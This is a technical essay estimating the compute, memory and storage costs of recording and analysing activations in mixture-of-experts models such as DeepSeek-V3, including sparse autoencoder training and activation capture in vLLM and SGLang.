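In DeepSeek-V3, routed experts hold 97% of the weights, but routed and shared experts together account for only 63% of the arithmetic. Attention accounts for most of the rest, and sparser routing doesn't reduce it. Selecting four routed experts per token instead of eight would cut the forward pass's arithmetic by only 28%. The routers use almost no compute, but a researcher who wants only the routing record still has to run the rest of the model.

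### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts weights, but attention also compares each token with the tokens before it, and that work grows with the length of the text. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the dimensions needed to estimate it. In prefill, each of the 128 attention heads in a layer takes the dot product of two 192-entry vectors, then adds a weighted 128-entry vector to a sum. For each earlier token, this comes to 640 operations per head, or about 5 million across all heads and layers.

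In a text of 4,096 tokens, a token has 2,048 others before it on average, so this part of attention adds about 10 billion operations to the 73 billion. For a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens it adds 25 billion. At around 29,000 tokens it costs as much as everything else together, and at 131,072 tokens it costs more than four times as much. (All of these are calculated.)

Dictionary training often uses much shorter texts. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens, a length at which the extra compute would be negligible. They also warned that 64 tokens may be too few for a model to show its most interesting behaviour.

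The rule also ignores the time that GPUs spend exchanging data. When a layer's experts sit on different GPUs, the GPUs have to send each token's vector to its experts and send the results back. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, count one byte per vector entry sent to each of nine experts and two bytes per entry returned. That makes about 190 KB per token in each MoE layer, or 11 MB per token over the whole model (calculated).

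During training, DeepSeek-AI spread each layer's routed experts over eight servers, and communication took about as long as computation. They hid most of the communication time by computing on one batch while sending data for another. They reported speeds of 160 GB per second for links between GPUs inside a server and 50 GB per second for links between servers. A research group that can fit the model into a single server therefore avoids the slower links.

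Uneven load on the experts also slows computation. On an eight-GPU server, each GPU might hold 32 of a layer's 256 routed experts, and the layer is finished only when the busiest GPU is. If that GPU receives 1.5 times the average number of tokens, the routed experts take 50% longer than they would under an even load. For prefill, DeepSeek-AI gives each GPU an extra copy of a heavily used expert and revises the selection about every ten minutes. A researcher who runs only code or only mathematics through the model may well see a worse imbalance than a company serving mixed requests.

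Published speeds give some idea of how much these omissions matter. SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input tokens per second per server on 12 servers of eight H100s each. At 74 billion operations per token, that is about 480 trillion operations per second per GPU. The H800, a similar GPU, has a peak of 1,979 trillion at 8-bit precision, according to LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025). So even a well-tuned system reached only about a quarter of that peak.

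LMSYS also reports 16,500 input tokens per second per server on the H20, a GPU with less than a sixth of the H800's computing power. With eight GPUs to a server, that would be about half of the H20's peak computing power, probably because slower arithmetic leaves more time for data to arrive.

### Gradients

Gradient-based methods add a backward pass to the forward pass. To find the features behind a behaviour, for example, Gao and colleagues picked next tokens that fit the behaviour and others that didn't. They ran a backward pass from the difference in the model's scores for the two groups, then ranked features by activation times gradient.

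The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* distinguishes three multiplications for a layer that computes $y = Wx$:

- Fprop computes $y$ in the forward pass.
- Dgrad computes the gradient at $x$ from the gradient at $y$.
- Wgrad computes how the output would respond to a change in $W$ itself.

The forward pass, the gradients with respect to activations, and the gradients with respect to weights (Wgrad) each take about two operations per active weight. Training needs all three, or 222 billion operations per token for DeepSeek-V3. A researcher who only wants activation gradients can skip Wgrad, which lowers the total to 148 billion, twice that of a forward pass.

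Skipping weight gradients doesn't reduce the computation needed to compare tokens inside attention. This step multiplies activations by other activations, so the backward pass must compute a gradient for each side and takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. For texts of 4,096 tokens, the total is about 177 billion operations per token without weight gradients and 250 billion with them (calculated from the finer counts above). The second figure matches the estimate by Zhao and colleagues, who put training compute at that length at 250 billion operations per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B.

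Not all of their figures fit the rule exactly. They give 394 billion operations per token for a dense model with 72 billion parameters, but six operations per weight alone would make 432 billion.

The backward pass goes only through the experts that the token used, so the roughly tenfold saving over Llama applies to it too. The researcher can also stop it early. To get the gradient at the residual stream after layer 37, it has to cover only the output matrix and the last 24 layers, which adds about 30 billion operations to those of the forward pass. Software that recomputes intermediate values to save memory will need up to one more forward pass.

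### Prefill, decode and the size of the batch

A GPU has to fetch a weight from memory before multiplying by it. In prefill, the GPU uses each fetched weight for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic limits its speed. When the model generates a single text, the GPU uses each fetched weight for only one token, and its processors are mostly idle until the next weights arrive.

Oncescu and colleagues write the time an MoE layer takes as

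$$t = b\,T + a\,B\,k,$$

where $T$ is the number of distinct experts that the batch uses, $b$ is the time to fetch one expert, $B$ is the number of tokens in the batch, $k$ is the number of experts per token, and $a$ is the time one expert needs to process one token. In small batches the first term dominates, so the layer's time depends on how many experts the GPU has to fetch. Measurements in *BASE* (2026) support this. When its method capped the number of experts fetched per layer at various values from 4 to 32, the time for a generation step rose almost exactly in a straight line on three model architectures.

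The second term dominates only when each expert has enough tokens, which Oncescu and colleagues estimate to be 100 to 200. A dense layer needs a batch of only that size. In DeepSeek-V3, each expert receives one token in 32 on average, so the batch must contain 3,200 to 6,400 tokens (calculated). Prefill reaches that size with a handful of documents, but decode would need thousands of texts in progress at once.

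The MoE design does worst with batches between one text and several thousand. The next table uses the earlier expert-coverage formula to estimate how many weights each model must fetch to add one token to every text in the batch.

| Texts generated at once | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama's weights per DeepSeek weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37B | 405B | 11 |
| 8 | 163B | 405B | 2.5 |
| 64 | 584B | 405B | 0.7 |
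| 256 | 670B | 405B | 0.6 |

Llama and DeepSeek-V3 fetch the same number of weights at a batch size of about 28 texts, and DeepSeek-V3 fetches more in larger batches. Real tokens share experts more than the formula assumes, so the actual crossover comes at a larger batch size. In the last row, Llama's arithmetic would already take longer than fetching its weights, so its advantage is smaller than the ratio of weights fetched. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) concludes that an MoE model needs many more simultaneous users to become economical. The attention caches for that many users take up so much memory that the model no longer fits on one server.

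Interactive research usually involves one text or a few at a time, and the table still shows a large advantage for DeepSeek-V3 at that scale. Some of that advantage holds in practice. Zhao and colleagues report that the older DeepSeek-V2, with 21 billion active parameters, reaches nearly 20 tokens per second on a personal computer with an AI chip, while dense models of about 70 billion parameters typically stay below ten.

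But work other than fetching weights also takes time. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) examines a technique in which the large model checks several drafted tokens in one step. Such a step uses more experts than a step for a single token, so it was predicted to take longer in proportion to the weights it fetches, but it took less time than that. The prediction was only slightly off for Mixtral, which has large experts, but far off for Qwen3-235B, which has many small ones. Evidently, part of each step's time doesn't depend on the number of experts fetched. A model with small experts and few active weights still spends that time, so its real advantage over Llama on a single text is probably well below a factor of 11.

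Communication between servers also limits generation speed when the experts are spread over several of them. Zhao and colleagues calculate a best case of 14.76 milliseconds per generated token, or 67 tokens per second, with links of 50 GB per second and about 32 tokens per device at a time. At best, a 10,000-token reasoning trace would take about two and a half minutes. They calculate a theoretical limit of about 1,200 tokens per second for 72 GPUs connected by much faster links, but nobody had tested this.

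Large services narrow the gap between prefill and decode by handling many requests together. The SGLang Team measured 22,300 generated tokens per second per server, a bit under half its rate for input tokens, and LMSYS measured 5,700 on the H20, about a third of its input rate. DeepSeek-AI decodes on at least 320 GPUs, with one expert per layer on each GPU, and still finds that memory access is the bottleneck. A researcher steering one answer on a private server has no other requests to share the fetched weights with.

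### Goodfire's run on Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* is the most detailed public account of recording activations at this scale. To train an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter reasoning model from Moonshot AI, the company recorded the residual stream at one layer for 3 billion tokens. An eight-GPU server processed 14,000 tokens per second while recording, and ten servers finished the job in about six hours. Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week.

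Running ten eight-GPU servers for six hours uses 480 GPU-hours. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek-AI assumed for its own training, the recording would cost about $960. A full week on the same 80 GPUs would use 13,440 GPU-hours and cost nearly $27,000. For a small academic group, that difference could easily determine whether the study happens.

Much of the speed comes from two choices. Goodfire recorded only in prefill, which works even for answers the model wrote earlier. Recording only in prefill also let the engineers leave out support for an optimisation that mainly speeds up decode.

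The other choice was to keep the model from waiting for the disk, because stopping it for every transfer would severely reduce throughput. The GPU quickly copies each activation into a reserved part of its own memory and continues with the next computation. Meanwhile, one CPU thread moves the copy to CPU memory, and another compresses it and writes it to disk (about 33 TB in total). With vectors of 7,168 entries at 16 bits, 14,000 tokens per second produce only about 200 MB per second on each server (calculated).

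Goodfire built its recorder into SGLang, an open-source serving engine that merges unrelated texts into one long batch and cuts long texts into chunks. The writing thread therefore has to separate these batches and label each vector with its text and position. Goodfire recorded just after the eight GPUs combine their results, when each holds the complete residual stream, to avoid assembling vectors from pieces on different GPUs.

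All these figures are Goodfire's own, and the company doesn't say which GPUs it used, what the naive approach was, or how fast the same servers run without recording. If Kimi K2 Thinking has 32 billion active parameters, like Kimi K2.6, then 14,000 tokens per second works out to about 112 trillion operations per second per GPU. That is less than a quarter of what the SGLang Team got from DeepSeek on H100s. Some of the difference may come from the recording, the hardware, or Goodfire's choice to run the model on single servers rather than spread its experts over several.

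At the same number of operations per second, recording 3 billion tokens would take about 550 GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3 and 6,000 for Llama 3.1 405B. The Llama estimate is probably too high, because dense models usually get closer to the hardware's peak. If an eight-GPU server instead generated a single answer at 50 tokens per second, an assumed but plausible speed, each token would take as much server time as 280 tokens did in Goodfire's run.

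### Training the dictionary

After recording the activations, the researcher trains a dictionary on them. For vectors with $d$ entries and a dictionary of $W$ features, an SAE has an encoder matrix and a decoder matrix with $dW$ weights each. Training it with ordinary dense arithmetic takes six multiplications per token, each of $2dW$ operations, for a total of $12dW$. Two make up the forward pass, one for each matrix. The other four compute the gradients for the encoder, the decoder, the feature strengths and a bias that the SAE subtracts from its input.

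Most of this work is multiplication by zero, because only a few dozen or a few hundred features are active on a token. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU routines, called sparse kernels, that skip the zeros. Only the encoder's forward pass must stay dense, because the SAE must compute every feature before selecting the strongest. The compute per token then approaches $2dW$, a sixth of the dense figure.

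The next table compares these costs with the cost of a forward pass through the model under study. All the costs are calculated and given in billions of operations per token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 3 billion active parameters and vectors of 2,048 entries, while Llama 3.1 405B has vectors of 16,384 entries.

| Model | Features | SAE training, sparse kernels | SAE training, dense | Model's forward pass |
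|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65,536 | 0.9 | 5.6 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,048,576 | 15 | 90 | 74 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,048,576 | 4.3 | 26 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1,048,576 | 34 | 206 | 810 |

A dictionary of 65,536 features takes 1 to 8% as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's forward pass. With a million features, the share rises to between 20 and 122%. For Llama it would be 4 to 25%, although Llama's dictionary takes more than twice as much compute in absolute terms. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a million-feature dictionary takes from 0.7 to more than four times as much compute as the forward pass. Sparse routing reduces the compute needed to run the model but not the compute needed for the dictionary, so the bottleneck shifts from running the model to training the dictionary.

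Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked at this size in *SAE Interprets MoE*, training SAEs with 1,048,576 features on three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about 3.2 billion tokens for each. One forward pass can supply activations from all three layers, which makes the SAEs' share of the compute three times larger than in the table. The team's sampling reduces that share, because they kept only 512 activations from each example to make batches more varied. If the examples averaged 2,048 tokens, the model had to process four tokens for each one kept. That would take 24 billion operations, nearly as many as training one SAE on the kept token with dense arithmetic.

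Covering every layer raises the compute much further. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen Team trained dictionaries on the residual stream at all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, in two sizes of about 32,000 and 128,000 features. Either size takes little compute for a single layer, but over 48 layers the two sets together take between 32 and 193 billion operations per token, or roughly 5 to 32 times the model's forward pass (calculated, assuming both sets used the same tokens). The team made the larger size only for its MoE models, to capture finer detail. The dictionaries for its dense models have 16 features per vector entry, and those for the MoE models have up to 64.

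Larger dictionaries also need more text. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE on GPT-4 needs before it stops improving grows roughly as $W^{0.65}$. Since the compute per token grows in proportion to $W$, total training compute grows as $W^{1.65}$. Going from 65,536 to 1,048,576 features would take 6 times as many tokens and 97 times as much compute to train the dictionary (calculated), while the compute for running the model would rise only sixfold. They point out that the trend must break at some point, because otherwise each feature would have almost no tokens to learn from.

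Operation counts don't translate directly into hours, though, because training a dictionary uses a few large multiplications, which suit a GPU much better than an MoE model's many small ones. If training runs at 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of the H800's 16-bit peak, a million-feature SAE for DeepSeek-V3 would take about 190 GPU-hours on 3 billion tokens with dense arithmetic. With sparse kernels it would take perhaps 30, on the optimistic assumption that they run equally fast. Recording the activations at Goodfire's speed would take 550 GPU-hours. For a single dictionary at a single layer, running the model would therefore still take more GPU time than training the dictionary.

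That changes when the researcher has to train several dictionaries, as is normal. If the activations are stored, one recording is enough for every attempt, but each new setting requires another training run. For one of their baselines on the small model GPT-2, Gao and colleagues tried four learning rates and five strengths of the sparsity penalty. Three dense runs at full size would already take more compute than the recording for DeepSeek-V3, so it makes sense to tune on small dictionaries first, as Gao and colleagues did for learning rates.

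Gao and colleagues also suggest building the dictionary as a mixture of experts. A small router would send each activation to one part of the dictionary, and the SAE would compute only that part's features. With 16 parts, the encoder's dense multiplication for a million features on DeepSeek-V3 would take about 0.9 billion operations per token, the same as for an undivided dictionary of 65,536 features. Researchers would then have to account for the dictionary's router as well as the model's own when they interpret the results.

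## Which activations to store

A researcher can train any number of dictionaries on one recording, but only on the activations it contains. An MoE layer has more activations to record than a dense one, and for DeepSeek-V3 the largest set a researcher could store takes about 5,000 times as much disk space as the smallest.

Saving only the text would take even less space, 4 GB for a billion tokens at four bytes per token ID. In principle, this is enough to answer any question about the activations, because they can all be recomputed from the text and the weights. But each new question would then require running the model again, which takes about 160 GPU-hours per billion tokens at the speed of Goodfire's recording. Storing activations makes sense when it saves enough of these runs.

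### Sizes in DeepSeek-V3

The sizes below follow from the dimensions in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* if every number takes 16 bits except an expert's index. The index fits into one byte because each layer has 256 routed experts. A petabyte (PB) is 1,000 TB.

| Activations | Numbers per token and layer | One layer, per token | All layers, per token | All layers, per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
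| Routing record | 8 expert indices, 8 routing weights | 24 bytes | 1.4 KB | 1.4 TB |
| All router scores | 256 | 512 bytes | 30 KB | 30 TB |
| Residual stream | 7,168 | 14.3 KB | 874 KB | 874 TB |
| Hidden vectors of the 9 experts that run | 9 × 2,048 | 36.9 KB | 2.1 MB | 2.1 PB |
| Separate outputs of those 9 experts | 9 × 7,168 | 129 KB | 7.5 MB | 7.5 PB |

The residual stream covers all 61 layers and the other rows cover the 58 MoE layers.

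Researchers train many SAEs on the residual stream at one layer, which shows what concepts the model represents at that depth. Recording all 61 layers also shows where a concept first appears and where it fades. Researchers can use the routing record to answer simpler questions, such as whether an expert mostly processes code. The hidden vectors contain the values of the expert neurons, so researchers can use them to explain single neurons. The separate expert outputs show what each expert added to the residual stream.

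Router scores also show which experts almost ran. In DeepSeek-V3, the eight experts that run aren't always the eight with the highest scores, because of the load-balancing bias and because the model sends each token to at most four nodes (servers), which can exclude a high-scoring expert on another node. Code that reconstructs the selection from stored scores has to apply both rules. Storing the scores at 16 bits may also be too coarse. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, so the scores of the eighth and ninth experts can round to the same value. Saving the scores at 32 bits takes 59 KB per token, which is still little compared with the residual stream.

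Storing each expert's output separately takes much more space when a layer is split into many small experts, because more of them run per token. Mixtral runs two experts per token, so their separate outputs take twice as much space as their sum, compared with nine times in DeepSeek-V3. The total number of experts affects only the space needed for router scores. At the most common capture point, one layer's residual stream, DeepSeek-V3 takes less space per token than the dense model Llama 3.1 405B, which takes 33 KB.

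Goodfire's recording of Kimi K2 Thinking provides a check on this arithmetic. Three billion vectors of 7,168 entries take up 43 TB at 16 bits per entry, and Goodfire reports about 33 TB after compression. Lossless compression could plausibly save a quarter of the space, because activations in a layer tend to have similar magnitudes, which makes some of their bits repetitive. With the same compression, the residual stream at all 61 layers of DeepSeek-V3 would still take up about 670 TB per billion tokens.

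Disk write speed is also a problem. At the speed of Goodfire's servers, the separate outputs from all layers would amount to 105 GB per second, which would take 21 disks writing 5 GB per second each.

### What the sum hides

The summed output of a mixture-of-experts layer doesn't determine what each expert contributed. In the toy layer from the first section, one expert contributed only to the first coordinate of the output (1.46, 1.08) and the other only to the second, but the sum would be the same if one expert had produced all of it and the other nothing. In DeepSeek-V3, the sum has 7,168 numbers, while the nine expert outputs added to produce it have 64,512 in total. The residual stream after the layer is even less informative about the experts, because it also contains the outputs of attention and earlier layers.

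Some methods need each expert's output before the layer adds the outputs together. *The Router Already Knows* (Bistras and Johnson, 2026), for example, gives each expert in one layer of Google's Gemma 4 its own small dictionary. The expert outputs in that layer take up 45 KB per token, or 450 GB for the paper's 10 million training tokens (calculated). That is manageable for one layer and a small corpus.

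Zhuo and colleagues train their SAE on the sum and still trace its features to experts. An SAE's encoder multiplies the layer's output by a matrix and adds a bias, and both steps preserve sums. The strength of an active feature $i$ therefore splits exactly into one term per expert:

$$f_i = b_i + \sum_j g_j\,\big(w_i \cdot E_j(x)\big)$$

Here $w_i$ is the encoder's row for the feature, $b_i$ is its bias, and $g_j$ and $E_j(x)$ are the routing weight and output of expert $j$. Suppose a feature in the toy layer has $w = (1, 0.5)$ and no bias. Its strength is 2.0, of which expert 4 contributes 1.46 and expert 2 contributes 0.54.

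Training this SAE requires only the summed output, but the split requires the separate ones. Zhuo and colleagues computed their statistics on 1.5 billion tokens of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Saving eight separate outputs for each of those tokens would take 49 TB per layer. The statistic itself is much smaller, since it is an average share for each pair of expert and feature. With 128 experts and 1,048,576 features, it fits into a table of about 0.5 GB. A researcher who already has the SAE can compute the shares while the model runs, add them to the table, and discard the outputs straight away. (These sizes are calculated.)

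Herbst and colleagues use a rougher measure of contribution that doesn't require an SAE. They multiply each expert's routing weight by the length of its output vector, $g_i \lVert E_i(x) \rVert_2$. They argue that selection alone doesn't show that an expert contributed, because a selected expert may still output a vector close to zero. In the toy layer, expert 4's routing weight is 2.7 times expert 2's, but expert 2's output is twice as long, so expert 4 contributes 1.46 and expert 2 contributes 1.08. Storing this number for the nine active experts in every MoE layer of DeepSeek-V3 takes about 1 KB per token. The measure ignores direction, so it can't distinguish two large outputs that cancel each other from two that add up.

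### Rebuilding a layer from its input

The router and all the experts in an MoE layer take the same input vector. A researcher who saves this vector and has the layer's weights can rerun the layer to recover the router scores, the choice of experts, the experts' hidden vectors, their separate outputs and the sum of those outputs. The input takes up 14.3 KB per token, a ninth of the space needed for the separate outputs.

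DeepSeek-V3, like most current models, rescales the residual stream to a standard size before passing it to the router and experts. It is better to save the vector from before this step, because the researcher can easily repeat the rescaling and can also add the layer's output to the unscaled vector to get the residual stream after the layer.

For a billion tokens and one layer, 14.3 TB of inputs and 11.3 GB of 8-bit expert weights replace 129 TB of separate outputs and 37 TB of hidden vectors. Over all 58 MoE layers, 831 TB of inputs and 656 GB of weights replace 9.6 PB. (All of these are calculated.)

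Rerunning one layer takes about 0.8 billion operations per token, roughly 1% of a forward pass through the model. At 112 trillion operations per second, the estimated speed per GPU in Goodfire's run, one GPU would process a billion tokens in two hours and cost $4 at the rental price used earlier. Reading 129 TB of stored outputs from a disk at 5 GB per second takes seven hours. Recomputing is faster unless the storage delivers more than about 18 GB per second. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of this for DeepSeek-V3, but recomputing would still be faster than reading from the 5 GB per second disk if the estimate were off by a factor of two.

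An MoE layer processes each token's vector separately, so researchers can mix tokens from any texts in a batch, or rerun the layer on only the tokens they need. The routing record is most useful for selecting those tokens, because it lists which ones used each expert. To study a single expert, researchers can run only that expert on its tokens, about 31 million in a billion if the load is even. The arithmetic takes less than a minute, but loading the vectors probably takes longer.

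Saving the hidden vectors is a possible middle course. Bistras and Johnson write an expert's output as $y = W_i h$, where $h$ is the hidden vector and $W_i$ is the expert's last matrix. Rebuilding the outputs from hidden vectors takes a third of the arithmetic of a full rerun, but in DeepSeek-V3 these vectors take up 2.6 times as much space as the input. Saving them seems worthwhile only for someone who reads the same neurons repeatedly. Each expert's full output of 7,168 numbers is hardly ever worth saving, because it can be computed from the 2,048 numbers in the hidden vector and a known matrix.

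Storing is better than recomputing for anything smaller than the input, such as routing records, contribution sizes and running averages. It is also better when the exact values from the original run matter, because a rerun at a different precision or batch size may select a slightly different set of experts. The researcher can prevent this by saving the routing record with the input and making the rerun use the recorded experts. For one layer, the record adds 24 bytes to the 14,336-byte input, or less than 0.2%.

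The residual stream after the layer can't take the place of the input. If $r$ is the vector before the MoE layer, the vector after it is

$$r' = r + \mathrm{MoE}(\mathrm{norm}(r)).$$

Recovering $r$ from $r'$ would require knowing what the layer added, which depends on $r$. In the toy layer without a shared expert, the input $(1, 2)$ becomes $(2.46, 3.08)$. Feeding this vector back into the router gives routing weights of 0.92 and 0.08 instead of the correct 0.73 and 0.27. The mistake is easy to miss because the router still selects the right two experts.

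A researcher can recompute a layer's expert activations from the residual stream after the *previous* layer if every position of the text was saved. Layer 30's attention block turns the vectors from layer 29 into the input of layer 30's experts, and it needs the vectors for all earlier tokens. Goodfire captured the residual stream just after a layer's feed-forward block had added its output. Recordings of complete texts at that point would be enough to recompute the expert activations of the next layer, but not those of the recorded layer itself.

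### Where software can catch the values

In a simple implementation, each expert is a separate module that writes its output to GPU memory, where a few lines of code can copy it. Serving engines rearrange this work for speed.

In large deployments, such as the one vLLM describes for the DeepSeek-V3 family, the experts are on different GPUs, so the eight routed outputs for one token may be computed on eight GPUs in as many as four servers. Each GPU also groups its tokens by expert before multiplying, so the rows in its memory no longer follow the order of the text. A recorder has to save the reordering too, so that researchers can match each row to its token.

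*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents DMI-Lib, a library that records internal values from running models. It runs a separate recorder on each GPU. Each recorder saves only the values its GPU holds and labels them with the GPU's position in the deployment. The researcher combines the recordings afterwards, so the GPUs don't have to exchange extra data while the model runs.

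Other deployments cut every expert's matrices into slices, one per GPU. Each GPU computes a partial output for each selected expert, and the GPUs add their parts together. SGLang has an option that merges the sum over experts with the sum over GPUs. With this option on, no GPU holds the complete output of any expert.

Fused kernels also limit which activations can be stored. A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU, and a fused kernel carries out several steps in one go, keeping the values in between in fast memory on the chip. Yu and colleagues point out that a recorder can only capture values that exist in the GPU's main memory. *Beyond Hidden States*, a ProjectDMX piece by the makers of DMI-Lib, reports that common fused attention kernels never write out the attention scores, so no recorder can save them without a change to the kernel. A fused expert kernel can make the hidden vectors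 and separate outputs unavailable to a recorder in the same way.

Even the router can be part of a fused kernel. vLLM's *Routed Experts Replay* explains that for some 8-bit models the kernel selects the experts itself, so vLLM had to make the kernel output their indices.

Hooks, the standard way to observe a model in the PyTorch programming framework, capture only the inputs and outputs of whole modules. For an MoE layer, these are the vector that enters and the sum of the experts' outputs that leaves. Researchers don't need to record each expert's output separately, because they can recompute it from the input.

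Recording activations also slows the model down. Yu and colleagues measured an overhead of 0.4–6.8% for DMI-Lib, 34–60% for PyTorch hooks and 54–71% for the NNsight library on dense models of up to 14 billion parameters, with seven capture points per layer. DMI-Lib's advantage disappears when the recordings exceed what the connection between GPU and CPU can carry. In a prefill test, a small set of capture points added 13–32% to the running time, while all 325 points added 575–726%. They didn't test an MoE model, so its overhead could be quite different.

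A recorder can slightly change the model's output. When the engine would normally merge two steps, capturing the value between them forces the GPU to round that value to 16 bits. On a small dense Qwen3 model, Yu and colleagues found that most capture points left the output identical to the last bit, but capturing two of the vectors inside attention changed it. In an MoE model, a difference that small could still make the router choose a different expert when two are nearly tied. A sensible check is to run a few texts with the recorder on and off and compare the routing records.

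### What vLLM and SGLang can export

vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* saves the residual stream at chosen layers, along with the token numbers, in one file per request. It saves nothing for individual experts. The vectors seem to come from the boundaries between layers, since ProjectDMX counted 37 of them for a model with 36 layers. To get the input of an MoE layer, the researcher would therefore have to rerun that layer's attention block on the saved vectors.

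vLLM has included the feature since version 0.18.0. *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, by Schmitt-Ulms, says that it saves hidden states only for prompt tokens and that, at the time of writing, it worked only on a single server. Neither limit matters much for recording existing text with DeepSeek-V3, because the whole text can be the prompt and the 8-bit model fits on one server with eight H200s. According to the documentation, users must also turn off chunked prefill, which splits long texts into pieces to save memory. Schmitt-Ulms calculates that four layers of Qwen3-8B produce 268 MB for a text of about 8,000 tokens, too much to return in an ordinary response. The same request to DeepSeek-V3 would produce 470 MB.

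vLLM exports routing records through a separate feature, which returns the indices of the selected experts for every token and MoE layer. Its developers built it for reinforcement learning, where the training software has to use the same experts as the serving engine did. It covers generated text as well as prompts and reduces throughput by about 2% in vLLM's own test. The indices take 928 bytes per token for DeepSeek-V3 at two bytes each, or half that at one byte. The routing weights are missing, but the researcher can recompute them from the layer's input.

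Some details could easily spoil a dataset:

- If a text starts the same way as an earlier one, vLLM may reuse its cached results. It then returns −1 in place of the expert indices for those tokens.
- If the engine interrupts a request and resumes it later, the record can come back empty without an error message.
- The documentation describes an array that covers only the MoE layers, while the source code of vLLM reserves space for every layer. For DeepSeek-V3, the researcher should check whether the array has 58 layers or 61.
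- The feature doesn't yet work when different groups of GPUs hold different layers.

SGLang can return hidden states and selected experts with each response, and can write the tensors of chosen layers to a folder. It can also attach hooks to any module by name. A hook on the whole MoE block should receive the rescaled vector that goes to the router and experts, so this is probably the most direct way to capture the right input. The hooks are likely to slow the engine down, because they are Python functions that interfere with its compiled code. SGLang also merges the shared expert of DeepSeek-V3 with the routed ones by default, so some captured tensors may contain nine selected experts instead of eight, but a server option turns this off.

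### Keeping only some of the tokens

The simplest way to reduce storage is to save activations for fewer tokens. Zhuo and colleagues kept 512 randomly chosen positions per example, which took up 13 TB for one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Keeping every position would have taken 52 TB if the examples averaged 2,048 tokens (calculated).

Random sampling makes rarely used experts harder to study. An expert in DeepSeek-V3 that gets a hundredth of the average load processes one token in 3,200. That is about 310,000 tokens in a billion, but only about 3,100 in a random sample of 10 million. The sample preserves the expert's share of the data but may contain too few examples to train a dictionary or explain the expert's neurons.

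Storing a fixed number of positions per document also biases the sample toward short documents. With 512 positions per document, every token of a 512-token document is stored, but only one in 64 from a reasoning trace of 32,768 tokens. An expert used mainly on long reasoning traces is then underrepresented even relative to its actual use. A quarter of the data that Zhuo and colleagues used was reasoning traces, so their sample may well have this bias, though they don't report how long the examples were.

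With the routing record, the recorder can sample by expert instead. It sets a quota of, say, $m = 100{,}000$ tokens for each expert in a layer and keeps the first $m$ tokens that use that expert. After that, it keeps the $n$th such token with probability $m/n$, replacing a random stored one. Every token that used the expert is then equally likely to be in the final sample. For one layer of DeepSeek-V3, the 256 quotas contain at most 25.6 million vectors, or 367 GB, compared with 14.3 TB for the full billion tokens. Quotas for all 58 MoE layers would take at most about 21 TB.

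This sample deliberately contains too many tokens from rare experts, so any average over it needs a correction. If the quotas are independent, a token stays in the sample with probability

$$\pi = 1 - \prod_{i}\left(1 - \frac{m}{n_i}\right),$$

where the product runs over the token's selected experts and $n_i$ is the number of tokens that used expert $i$. Each saved token then counts $1/\pi$ times. For example, suppose seven of a token's experts each processed 30 million tokens and the eighth processed only 200,000. This token has a 51% chance of staying and counts about twice. A token whose eight experts all processed 30 million has a 2.6% chance and counts 38 times.

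Sampled inputs are enough to rerun an MoE layer, but rerunning attention requires the complete text. Sampled inputs also can't show how routing changes from one token to the next, but the routing record is small enough to keep for every token while sampling only the large vectors. Researchers should also save each vector's document number and position, so that anyone labeling a feature later can find the passage.

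### The smallest sufficient record for each question

The table assumes that the researcher can download the model's weights and records a billion tokens of DeepSeek-V3 without sampling. All sizes are calculated.

| Research question | Smallest sufficient record | Size |
|---|---|---|
| How often does each expert run? | One running count per expert | Under 1 MB |
| Which experts process which kinds of text? | Expert indices, all MoE layers | 0.5 TB |
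| Which selected experts contribute most? | Expert indices and contribution sizes, all MoE layers | 1.5 TB |
| Which experts almost ran in one layer? | All router scores for that layer, at 32 bits | 1 TB |
| Which concepts does the model represent at one layer? | Residual stream at that layer | 14.3 TB |
| How do those concepts change through the model? | Residual stream at all 61 layers | 874 TB |
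| What do the neurons of one expert respond to? | Layer inputs of the tokens that used it | About 0.45 TB |
| Which expert wrote a given feature in one layer? | Layer input and routing record | 14.3 TB |
| How does attention in one layer affect its router's choices? | Residual stream after the previous layer, with complete texts | 14.3 TB |
| What happens to the output after an edit? | The text, with a new run for each edit | 4 GB |

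## Finding features in a layer with many experts

To interpret recorded activations, researchers must first break them into units small enough to explain. The model's own neurons can serve as these units without extra training. DeepSeek-V3 has about 30.5 million expert neurons, and each token uses about 1.1 million of them. The dense model Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with 53,248 feed-forward neurons each, or about 6.7 million in all, and every token uses all of them. (These counts are calculated.) Explaining how DeepSeek-V3 processes one token therefore involves about a sixth as many neurons as in Llama, but cataloguing all its expert neurons involves 4.5 times as many.

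A neuron in an expert may be easier to explain than one in a dense model. Herbst and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect a concept from the values of a few neurons. In dense models, probes on a single neuron often did badly and improved when given more neurons. In MoE experts, a probe on one neuron was often nearly as good as a probe on a larger group. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) suggests a reason, based on experiments with toy networks that have 100 input features. A feature that the router sends to one expert competes for space only with that expert's other features, so there is less pressure to pack several features into one neuron.

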